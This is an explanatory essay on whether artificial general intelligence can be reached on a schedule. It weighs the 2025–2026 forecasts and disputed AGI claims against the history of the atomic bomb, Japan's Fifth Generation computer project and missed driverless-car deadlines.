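# Can artificial general intelligence be reached on a schedule?

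## What the claim says and what it would mean to schedule AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do the cognitive work people can do across nearly all fields. Today's debate centres on large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and are then usually trained further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, recounts that AGI began as a rallying term for a small group of researchers who held on to the idea of thinking machines through the 1990s, when the idea had little support. The term has since guided trillions of dollars of investment. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes AGI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations.

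AI executives now give many dates for reaching AGI. Critics object that the last step depends on discoveries, especially in how well machines handle unfamiliar situations, and that nobody can predict when a discovery will happen. Their opponents answer that steady investment in existing methods will be enough to reach AGI, or that whatever is missing will be found soon enough not to matter.

### How the machines learn

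A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs the network on examples, measures the error in its answers, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error. An LLM trains on text to predict the next word. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in Musser's article that this task is less narrow than it looks, because predicting well requires grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world.

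Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts problems, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring approaches more likely. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told Kantrowitz in April 2026, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that a long first phase of training produces a base model, reinforcement learning then has the model practise solving problems in many settings, and a last stage refines its behaviour. Scaling means improving such a system with more computing power, data or parameters without changing the basic method.

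Most of the dispute is about generalisation, which means doing well on problems that differ from those in training. For example, a program that can only fit straight lines might have to learn squaring from three examples (10 gives 100, 11 gives 121, 12 gives 144). The best line through those points is 22x − 120.3. The program is accurate between 10 and 12, giving 132.7 for 11.5 when the right answer is 132.25. But for 20 it gives about 320, and the right answer is 400. A million more examples between 10 and 12 would leave its answer for 20 at about 319.

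The program's owner could collect examples near 20 and fit a separate line there, then do the same near 30, and so on, but this works only where somebody has collected examples. If the owner instead let the program draw curves, the original three examples would be enough for every number. That requires a change of method, however many examples the owner collects. A generalisation barrier is a supposed limit of this kind, one that more of the same training will not remove.

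Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI's models had the best numbers in programming competitions but had never seen a working company's messy code, and that OpenAI fell behind as a result. From about the middle of 2025, the company gathered training data and built practice environments full of interruptions and mess, and he says it has caught up. By OpenAI's account, then, training the models on more kinds of situations worked. Brockman also believes that deep learning already recovers the underlying rules that generated the data and can apply them in new contexts. If he is wrong, each success comes from training on more situations in advance, and the question is how many situations there are to cover.

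### The claim in its strongest form

The case against scheduling AGI is that it needs at least one ability that present methods will not produce at any scale, so somebody has to discover how to produce it. Nobody can plan a discovery the way a utility plans a power station, because anyone who could list the steps to the discovery would already have most of it. On this view, nobody can promise a date for AGI.

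The claim rules out only commitment to a date. It is compatible with AGI next year, since the missing idea could turn up next month, and with spending a great deal of money. Its weakness is that it treats three independent questions as one: whether a discovery is missing, whether anyone can predict when it will come, and whether money can bring it forward.

Informed people disagree about whether AGI still requires a discovery. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the debate over how far text models can go is settled and that "it is going to go to AGI." His evidence was OpenAI's view of its coming models and a physics problem that a model solved in twelve hours. That is weak support for such a broad claim, and his company depends on the claim. A Russian summary of the DeepMind report, *Что будет после AGI* (2026), lists weaknesses in present models, including in learning continuously and forming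 new concepts, and notes that researchers have not agreed on whether improved versions of existing designs can remove them.

The best-known poll comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, which published a panel report on the future of AI research in March 2025. Its survey drew 475 respondents, most of them academics. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76 per cent chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The question concerned a method and named no year, so the figure is not a forecast of a long wait, though people cite it as one. A respondent who thought that scaling needed one extra idea, due in eighteen months, would have given the same answer as one who expected to wait a century. The wording also leaves open what counts as a current approach. The respondents answered before any of the systems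 of 2026 existed, so the survey cannot show what those systems have changed.

Even if AGI depends on a discovery that has not yet been made, the date of that discovery may still be predictable in a statistical sense. An insurer cannot say when a given house will burn down but can price the risk from the rate at which houses burn. Similarly, if ideas of comparable importance have arrived at some average rate, one can estimate the odds of the next one arriving by a given date, though the estimate requires care about which ideas to count. These odds fall well short of a guarantee, but they are much more useful than no estimate, and much of the rhetoric about unpredictable breakthroughs ignores them.

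Whether money helps is a separate question. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works with Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), he developed it over roughly six weeks with Anthropic's model Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The maintainers of Lean certified the proof, although the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, still lists it as open. If spending on computing power can produce discoveries in mathematics, it might also produce the ones that AGI still needs.

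The comparison with AGI is imperfect because the Riemann hypothesis was stated precisely 167 years before anyone proved it, and a machine can check a proposed proof. Nobody has stated precisely what the missing ingredient of AGI is. To test a candidate, a laboratory has to build it, train it at some scale and see what happens. VentureBeat adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the opening strategies. So the November results make it more plausible that money speeds discovery, but mainly for problems that someone has already posed well.

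Scheduling a project requires not only good odds of success but also a test, agreed beforehand, of when the work is finished, a list of steps with a rough estimate of how long each will take, and a reason to believe that extra money would shorten them. The builder of a power station has all of this. How much of it AGI developers have depends on how AI progress happens, which is disputed.

### Steady, bursty and gated progress

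Steady progress is the view that capability follows a trend we can extrapolate from investment and past rates. More effort produces roughly predictable gains in capability, and those gains are small and frequent. A leap far above the trend, or a long stall while budgets grow, would count against the view.

The claim's firmest support is the growth in inputs. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for algorithms that reach the same result with less computation. They round the product, 11.25, down to a tenfold yearly rise in what they call effective compute. They attribute the algorithmic gains mostly to the accumulation of many small changes, and less to a few breakthroughs. A planner can use a figure like this, but it measures computation rather than ability, and Genewein and colleagues say it is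 hard to predict how much ability a given increase in computation will produce. With strongly diminishing returns, exponential growth in computation would yield only linear growth in new capabilities.

On the bursty view, capability rises in irregular jumps, each set off by a new method. Effort produces large gains just after a new method appears and little once few easy gains are left. A forecaster should therefore expect to be wrong in both directions, and can give a date only as a wide range.

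The same progress can look steady over a long period and bursty over a short one. Brockman makes this point in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, crediting it to the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He says that everything is exponential when you zoom out, but that zooming in shows paradigm shifts, which are changes in the family of methods used to build AI systems. That is a fair point, but it helps with scheduling AGI only if the bursts come often. If a useful new method arrives every year or two, a five-year forecast can average over them. With a gap of fifteen years, the same forecast is a guess about whether the next method will arrive within those five years.

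The strongest form of the claim rests on a view called gated progress, which holds that AGI cannot arrive until one or more specific unsolved problems are solved, however much anyone spends in the meantime. On this view, spending raises scores nearly everywhere but leaves the gated ability about where it was, so machines end up brilliant at some things and worse than a child at others. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of LLMs, argued along these lines on 22 November 2026, after Elon Musk had announced the arrival of superintelligence. In El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), LeCun replies that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. The contrast is real, and learning speed is close to the central issue. But the example relies on physical tasks, which fall partly outside a definition of AGI that covers cognitive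 work.

The gated view would be refuted if a system acquired the missing ability through scaling alone. In practice this seldom happens, because the view's defenders can name a new missing ability whenever a machine acquires the old one. Musser notes that the field used to do this, redrawing the boundary between machine and human after chess, Go and chatbots. The view is worth taking seriously when its holder names the ability in advance and says what would count as having it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, has done so with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. They listed ten tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality.

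Genewein and colleagues do not choose between these views. They think the present pace might continue without a major blocker until at least the end of the decade, which would multiply effective compute by a thousand. They think the present paradigm may equally reach its natural limits by then.

### How the definition decides the date

Agüera y Arcas believes that AGI is already a few years old. He and Peter Norvig announced its arrival in a 2023 essay, arguing that the language models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He treats generality and skill as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first LLMs were general but barely articulate. Joscha Bach, who helped to found AGI research, disagrees in the same article by Musser. He says a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far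 less, whereas today's models are trained on vast amounts of text from the internet. The two could agree on every fact about a given model and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, addresses the problem by distinguishing minimal AGI from full AGI, as The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. An agent counts as minimal AGI once it can do the mental work that most people ordinarily do. Full AGI can do everything the human mind has managed, including exceptional feats such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, so if minimal AGI came in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. The choice of definition alone therefore moves the forecast date by up to six years.

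Legg also proposes a strict test. The system must pass a comprehensive suite of typical human tasks, and then teams of people with access to every detail of the system must search for months without finding a weak point. The test suits the dispute over generalisation well because the teams would look for problems unlike those in the training data.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a higher bar. At Davos in January 2026 he defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all". The system would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, not just prove one. It would also have to do what Einstein did with general relativity, create a genre of art that nobody had seen, and have the physical intelligence of athletes. Marcus (2026) reprints and endorses the passage in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. A machine could meet Legg's minimal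 definition and fail this one because it lacked physical skill. AGI in the sense of cognitive work across nearly all fields falls between the two. It requires more than most people typically do, but it doesn't require Einstein's originality or any physical skill.

Jensen Huang's announcement in September 2026 shows what happens when AGI is left undefined. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Within days Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips that trained it, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The same post gave the number of chips and promised 400,000 more. The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* carries the text. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that this was his second such announcement of the year.

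Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era and said that he personally thought "we're there". He was vaguer in the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, where he said that perhaps the previous model, perhaps Astra, or perhaps the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos, in *Jensen Huang Sebut AGI Telah Hadir, Nvidia Siapkan 400.000 Cip Baru* (2026), reports this definition alongside a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AGI is at the very least a badly defined term.

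The AGI Society, which has a conference and a journal on the subject, replied on 10 September with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The society observes that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that no generally accepted test exists. It then compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed, from Turing's imitation game onwards. Astra had done well on several, but nobody had directly tested it on others. The society also points out that feats spread across several systems do not show that any one of them is general. OpenAI had just disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, but it came from an internal model that was different from Astra and more capable.

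For scheduling, the episode matters more than who was right about Astra, because a deadline means something only if it can be missed. When the people who set the date decide afterwards what counts as meeting it, they can always report success, and their critics can always deny it.

### The forecasts and how they moved in 2026

Legg is the most useful forecaster to follow, because he stated his definition along with his odds. He had put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 per cent. On 25 November 2026, during that month's run of results in mathematics and physics, he brought the date forward, after holding to his old timeline for nearly two decades, according to VentureBeat. The business magazine Inc. Russia puts the new figure at 65 per cent. It refers only to "AGI", but it gives his earlier figure as 50 per cent, which was his estimate for minimal AGI. It also cautions that many of the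 November results had not yet passed independent checks.

A change of fifteen percentage points is modest. It still leaves about a one-in-three chance that minimal AGI does not arrive by 2028, which is too uncertain to count as a schedule.

Hassabis's forecast has moved much further. In December 2025 and again at Davos he put AGI five to ten years away, which from January 2026 meant 2031 to 2036. By late spring he was saying 2030, give or take a year. Later in 2026 he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine that it was two to three years away, which Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) gives as 2028 or 2029. The middle of his range moved about five years earlier in less than a year. Part of his new confidence comes from progress in autonomous agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. He has also acknowledged that he uses some of his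 urgent language to get governments and economists to pay attention, which is a reason to discount it a little.

Hassabis still believes that pieces are missing. In April 2026 he named continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved, and he later shortened his estimate anyway. He accepts the critics' premise but rejects their conclusion, apparently because he expects solutions soon. Tom's Guide reports the new date without his definition of AGI. If his Davos definition still stands, he expects an AI with Einstein's intellect and an athlete's body control by 2029, which is a far bolder forecast than Legg's. If he has relaxed the definition without saying so, that accounts for some of the five years he cut from his estimate.

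Marcus accepts the definition of AGI that Hassabis gave at Davos in January, and concludes from it that AGI is not close and will not come this decade. He wrote before the November results, but under that definition they weaken his case only slightly. The Riemann proof settled a conjecture that a human made in 1859, and Hassabis had said in advance that settling conjectures was not the test. The nearest thing to a new theory of physics was a framework for quantum gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran worked out with Astra. VentureBeat describes the framework as unverified and actively contested. If it held up, Marcus's conclusion would be harder to defend, though it would still be unclear how much of the work was Chandrasekaran's.

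## Two state programmes, the atomic bomb and Japan's Fifth Generation computer

People who think a government could buy AGI usually cite the atomic bomb. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) finds comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons throughout government rhetoric, policy debates and the press. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", after the American wartime programme that built the bomb. Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s comes up less often. It had government money, good engineers and a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason and converse, but it missed the goals that had made it famous. The two programmes differed most in what their planners already knew when they committed the money.

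### How physicists found the chain reaction

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, opened a discussion of splitting atoms at a meeting of the British Association. *Atomic Transmutation*, a report from the time, places the meeting in Leicester. Two days later *Splitting the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, reported Rutherford as saying that experiments had proved that hopes of releasing the atom's energy were "moonshine". A fuller version of the remark includes a condition that the newspaper left out, that he was talking about what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge".

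With that condition, he was right. Physicists at the time split atoms by firing protons at them, and so few protons hit a nucleus that the apparatus used far more energy than the reactions released. The AAAI survey included a similar question about AI, whether current approaches would be enough, and people have misread the answers in the same way.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in London, read about the speech in *The Times*. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates his response to 12 September, the day after Rutherford spoke, though historians dispute the timing. Szilard thought of using neutrons, which a nucleus does not repel because they carry no electric charge. If some element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, those two could release four, then eight, and so on. About eighty doublings would split every atom in a kilogram of uranium. Szilard patented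 the idea and assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

He did not know which element would work, or whether any would. He had thought about chain reactions for longer than anyone else, but after five years of searching he wrote to the Admiralty in December 1938 to suggest withdrawing the patent. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, who were not looking for a source of energy, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. The barium meant that uranium nuclei were splitting, which was the discovery he needed.

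Soon after the discovery of fission, Szilard went to Columbia University in New York to work with Enrico Fermi, who had just won the Nobel Prize. Szilard later recalled that Fermi's first response to the idea of a chain reaction was "Nuts!" When Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi pressed him, Fermi put the chance at about ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant that they might die of it.

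Fermi had good reason to doubt. A chain reaction depends on how many new fissions each fission causes on average, a number physicists call k. Over a thousand rounds of fission, a k of 1.01 multiplies the neutrons by about 21,000, while a k of 0.99 leaves about one in 23,000. Fermi recalled that a slightly higher or lower probability might have decided whether a chain reaction was possible. He also recalled that half a dozen American laboratories and three or four in Europe ran the same early experiment at about the same time. Once fission was known, physicists in many places could see what to measure next.

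The measurements still took years. *Chapter II. Statement Of The Problem*, from Henry Smyth's official history of the project, recounts that Fermi told the US Navy in March 1939 that both a controlled reaction and an explosive one might be possible, but that the data might be too limited for accurate predictions. By the summer of 1940 physicists could state the problem fairly clearly, but they could not say whether a chain reaction was achievable. At about that time Columbia received $6,000 from the government for the work. Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, then wrote to Szilard that a uranium reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, which might itself undergo fission. Neither Szilard nor Fermi had considered this.

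### What the United States knew when it paid for the bomb

By 1942 physicists had measured or estimated the main unknowns. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, had calculated in 1940 that a small mass of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would explode. A British committee reviewed the case, concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and estimated that material for the first one could be ready by the end of 1943. Chemists in California had made a tiny quantity of plutonium and shown that it undergoes fission. President Roosevelt approved construction in June 1942. Within weeks, Fermi's measurements on a small stack of graphite and uranium implied that k would exceed 1 in a large enough stack.

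Fermi's team ran the first nuclear reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, at about half a watt. The American Nuclear Society says that Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it. That is true of the reactor, but its builders already knew roughly how large to make it from three years of measurements.

The programme cost about $2 billion in the money of the time and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. More than nine-tenths of the money went into building plants and producing uranium and plutonium. The planners did not know which production method would succeed, so they paid for several at once. They funded uranium separation by magnets, by diffusion through porous barriers and by centrifuge, and later by heat. For plutonium, they built large graphite reactors and kept a heavy-water design in reserve. They dropped the centrifuge, and the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb passed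 through plants that used the other three methods.

The builders still ran into surprises. In September 1944 the first large plutonium reactor shut itself down within hours of starting because xenon-135, a product of fission, was absorbing its neutrons. DuPont, which built the reactor, had insisted on room for more fuel than the physicists' design required, and the extra fuel overcame the problem. Tests that year also showed that plutonium from reactors would go off too early in the planned bomb, which fired one piece of metal into another. The Los Alamos laboratory switched to a design that used explosives to crush a ball of plutonium, which a small group there had been studying since 1943. The plutonium bomb worked when the laboratory tested it in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945.

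The bomb came six and a half years after the discovery of fission and about three years after Roosevelt approved construction. This was a year and a half later than the British committee had hoped. An engineering stage can hold serious unknowns and miss its dates. But unlike Szilard in 1935, the builders of the bomb knew what each surprise put at risk, and they had spare capacity or a second design to fall back on.

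### Can anyone predict a discovery?

Szilard's long search fits an argument by the philosopher Karl Popper. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked theories that claim to foresee the course of history. As McDonough summarises the argument, the growth of knowledge influences human development, and nobody can predict that growth because they would have to know something before they came to know it.

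Alasdair MacIntyre restated the argument in *After Virtue* (1981) with a story set in the Stone Age. A man predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. His friend asks what a wheel is. The man describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and in doing so invents the wheel himself.

The argument holds for the content of a discovery, so any honest plan for AGI will lack instructions for building the missing part until somebody finds it.

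But people can say a lot about a discovery without knowing its content. They can describe what it has to do, as Szilard did when he wrote a patent that relied on an element he could not name. They can also estimate its probability, as Fermi did when he put the odds at ten per cent before anyone knew the answer. Popper accepted that his argument did not rule out some kinds of social prediction, such as forecasts of what will follow from given economic conditions.

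A defender of MacIntyre could object that Fermi had an easy case, because by 1939 the question was precise and a known kind of experiment could answer it. Odds on an entirely new concept have to come from comparison with past discoveries, and nobody can be sure which are comparable until the new one arrives. This is a good reason to give a wide range of odds. In 1933 a sensible person could have put the chance of atomic power by 1945 at one per cent or at twenty. But it doesn't justify refusing to give odds, and it counts equally against anyone who is certain that a discovery is far away.

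A rough estimate of the odds is enough to decide how much to spend. The US government spent $6,000 on chain-reaction research when the odds were poor and paid for factories once measurements had improved them, without ever having to promise a date for a discovery that nobody had made.

### Japan's bet on logic

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry, by contrast, committed to a ten-year plan at the start. It studied the idea for three years, presented it to an international audience in 1981, and in 1982 set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) with private firms. The name "Fifth Generation" followed four generations of hardware, from vacuum tubes to dense microchips. The new machines were meant to work with knowledge instead of mainly with numbers. The 1981 plans described computers that would translate between languages with a 100,000-word vocabulary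 and 90 per cent accuracy, understand speech and pictures, and draw conclusions from large stores of facts.

Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. An encyclopedia article, *Fifth Generation Computer*, gives slightly under ¥57 billion up to 1994, which it converts to about $320 million. The yen totals nearly agree, but the dollar figures differ because Ishikawa's implies an exchange rate of 130 yen to the dollar and the encyclopedia's about 178. In any one year, the project spent less than one per cent of what Japan's electronics and communications equipment industry spent on research and development.

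ICOT bet on logic programming. In a logic program, the programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer finds the steps that the programmer would have to write out in an ordinary program. For example, the facts might be that Aiko is a parent of Ben and that Ben is a parent of Chie, with a rule that a parent of a parent is a grandparent. When asked for Chie's grandparent, the computer looks for a chain of facts that fits the rule and finds Aiko. Each application of a rule is one inference. The planners wanted machines that made between 100 million and a billion inferences a second, when the computers of the time managed 100,000 at most.

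They hoped to reach that speed with parallel inference, in which hundreds of processors work on different parts of a problem at once. Logic seemed well suited to this because separate rules can often run side by side. But when a standard logic program reaches a dead end, it backs up and tries another rule, which is hard to coordinate across hundreds of processors. ICOT therefore adopted a kind of language in which a program commits to a rule once the rule has passed a test, and cannot go back. This made the machines practical, but programmers who wanted to search through alternatives had to write the search themselves.

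ICOT delivered working parallel machines, with an operating system and a programming language to run on them, and its fastest machines passed 100 million inferences a second. In his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* of June 1992, Wolfgang Bibel, a German researcher in the same field, praised the project for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both hardware and software, and for its enormous gains from parallel processing. According to a 1993 announcement, however, the project had achieved its objectives "to a certain extent".

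None of these machines could translate or converse as the 1981 plans had described, mainly because somebody still had to write down the knowledge they needed. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had explained the difficulty in 1960 with the sentence "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that the pen must be a child's playpen because a writing pen is too small to hold a box. A translation program needs that fact about sizes, and it will need a different fact for the next sentence. ICOT had no method for collecting millions of such facts or handling the exceptions to them.

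Greater speed helped less than one might expect. If a problem offers ten choices at every step, searching three steps deeper takes a thousand times as long. ICOT worked for ten years to raise speed from 100,000 inferences a second to 100 million, which would let such a search go exactly three steps deeper in the same time.

Progress in the Fifth Generation project was therefore gated. Spending raised the number the engineers were measuring but barely improved the ability the public had heard about. Ordinary computers also improved so fast that specialised logic machines lost much of their advantage. ICOT spent a follow-on phase after 1993 moving its software to standard workstations.

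Later evaluators have defended the project by disputing what its goals were. Bibel wrote that the public had mistaken a vision for the final targets. He conceded that an economist would call the project a total failure, with an economic impact "probably close to zero", but he expected the impact to become enormous in the long run. In *Japan's technology policy*, Nakamura and Shibuya (1996) argue that the project, which they say was completed in March 1995, was meant as basic research to benefit the international community and was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive.

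This defence is partly right. ICOT's working plan was narrower than the vision of 1981, and basic research deserves time. But the project's own planners had presented that vision, with figures for vocabulary and accuracy, so it is fair to check the results against them. Bibel's long-run forecast has also had more than thirty years to come true, but the systems that now translate and converse learn from huge collections of examples and derive little from ICOT's machines.

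No method available to the planners in 1982 was likely to meet their 1992 deadline. Neural networks would probably not have succeeded by then, because the computing power and digital text used to train today's systems did not exist, and neither did several of the methods. The Japanese ministry did turn to neural networks in the 1990s, with similar funding according to *Fifth Generation Computer*, but that programme did not produce conversational machines either.

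### The proposal for a Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, published its annual report. Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The USCC's *Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) proposes that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposes that the defence secretary give the AI industry's supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

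Both steps would have suited the bomb project in 1943, when it needed metal, electricity and factories quickly, but they would have done little for Szilard, who had not found an element with the right property. The recommendation includes no date, budget or account of what remains to be discovered.

The USCC's definition of the goal is also confused. It describes AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only matched people would meet the first half of the definition but not the second. The second half goes well beyond AGI in the ordinary sense, so a contractor would need to know which standard applied.

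Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and that the United States had to get there first. The programme would consist of contracts with AI companies, and the commission had left the details of those contracts to the executive branch. Kuiken pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also worked through contracts with industry.

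He was right that contractors did much of the work, since companies such as DuPont built and ran the big plants. But those contracts came after physicists had established that fission releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Kuiken's comparison depends on AI having reached the same point, and he didn't argue in the interview that it has. He argued instead that the United States should assume China might surprise it at any time. That may be a good reason to want AGI quickly, but it doesn't show that contracts can deliver it.

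The commission no longer seems to prioritise an AGI programme. In November 2025 the USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) named ten of its 28 recommendations as the most important. One of the ten, on competition in advanced technology, is classified, and none of the other nine repeats the call for an AGI programme. The closest is a national goal called "Quantum First", to gain an advantage in quantum computing by 2030 in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. A commission paper of March 2026, the USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), still uses the 2024 definition of AGI, but in a glossary. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers the layers of technology that AI depends on, and Radio Free Asia reported on 18 November that AI, chips and data security were its leading subjects.

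The executive branch has launched large AI initiatives, but they differ from the programme to build AGI that the commission wanted. The best funded, the Genesis Mission of November 2025, applies AI to research in many scientific fields. According to the government's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, it joins 15 federal agencies with companies, universities and national laboratories. By July 2026 agencies had committed over $5 billion to it for work on 278 projects, Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*.

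In September 2026 President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). On 4 October he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy under the director of national intelligence. MundoNow's *Trump Creates New Federal Force for Superintelligence* (2026) describes the force as a committee and says the new term is mainly a change of wording that leaves existing legal definitions in place. Researchers use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems far beyond human ability, so the government now applies the word to machines that do not meet that definition.

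Private investors already put far more money into AI than the government does, so funding is not the strongest argument for a state programme. The Atlantic Council's *AI innovation* puts federal funding for AI research and development at about $3.3 billion a year, roughly level for the past four years. It also notes that deep learning and reinforcement learning came out of academic laboratories with federal funding. If AGI still needs a discovery, the historical record favours many small grants to people with different ideas over a crash programme.

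### Is AGI already in its engineering stage?

Defenders of a crash programme can reasonably reply that the equivalent of discovering fission has already happened, because neural networks learn general abilities from data and keep improving as developers scale them up. On this view, the weaknesses that critics list, such as poor memory and unreliable reasoning, are real problems that nobody solved in advance, like the xenon in the plutonium reactor, but good engineers will solve them given time, money and spare capacity. Brockman's claim that the debate is settled amounts to this position.

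The defenders can add that AI systems, which the builders of the bomb did not have, could make the remaining discoveries if they take over much of the research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but consider it less clear how much that would speed up progress in AI capabilities. Their proposals are about preparing to control the pace of development, which shows how far the policy debate has moved since the commission called for a race.

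The reply could well be right, but the Fifth Generation's planners could have said much the same in 1982. Logic programs reasoned correctly about small problems, and faster machines let them handle larger ones. That improvement with scale did not lead to computers that could hold a conversation.

Evidence could distinguish the two situations. The bomb's planners could measure k in a small stack and use it to calculate what a large one would do. AI developers would have something similar if they could name a missing ability, measure it in small models, and publish a prediction of how it would grow with computing power, and if larger models then matched that prediction on problems unlike the training data. A rising average over many tests would not be enough, because the average can rise while the missing ability does not improve.

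A small working example would also be strong evidence. The Chicago reactor produced too little power to light a bulb, but it settled whether a chain reaction was possible. A modest AI system that kept learning new kinds of work for months, without being retrained by its developers or losing old skills, would settle whether one of the disputed abilities was possible. If several laboratories then reproduced it by different routes, as physicists reproduced the neutron experiments in 1939, a government or company could reasonably start scheduling that part of AGI. If instead computing power kept growing but the same weakness reappeared in each new model, the project would look more like ICOT's, and extra contracts would mostly buy faster versions of existing systems.

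## Driverless cars and their missed dates

Even with a small working example, it can be hard to predict when a technology will be finished. By 2007 several teams had cars that drove themselves around a mock town, yet the companies that took up the work spent more than a decade missing their own target dates for driverless cars on ordinary roads. Driverless taxis now run in American and Chinese cities, so researchers can check a long list of AI forecasts against what happened.

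### The promises and what followed

In March 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. The best entry covered a little over seven miles of the course, which was about 142 miles long. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's won. DARPA held the next contest at a disused air base in November 2007. The cars had to drive about 60 miles among other moving cars while obeying traffic law, and six finished.

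Google hired several of the leading engineers and began its own project in 2009. The project became the company Waymo in 2016. Its leaders and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, soon began giving dates for when driverless cars would arrive.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google: ordinary people will be able to use the cars within five years | In 2017 selected families near Phoenix got rides, with a Waymo employee at the wheel |
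| March 2015 | Chris Urmson, head of Google's project: the team wants the cars ready before his son can get a licence, in about four and a half years | In late 2019 a small group of testers near Phoenix got rides with nobody at the wheel |
| December 2015 | Musk: complete autonomy in about two years | At the end of 2017 Teslas still needed an attentive driver |
| October 2016 | Musk: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip |
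| March 2018 | Waymo: up to 20,000 new Jaguars could serve a million trips a day by about 2022 | In 2022 Waymo had a fleet of hundreds |
| April 2019 | Musk: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had none in service in 2020 |
| Mid-2025 | Musk: robotaxis for half of the US population by the end of 2025 | Tesla's robotaxis ran in Austin with safety monitors, and in the San Francisco area with human drivers |

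Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, reports the promise of 2025 and its outcome.

Waymo opened the first driverless taxi service to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. By that measure, Brin's five-year forecast took eight years to come true. Tesla began rides without a safety monitor in early 2026, ten years after Musk forecast that it would take two. Both measures are generous, since LeCun's standard is a car that can drive everywhere in all weather, and neither company's cars can do that yet.

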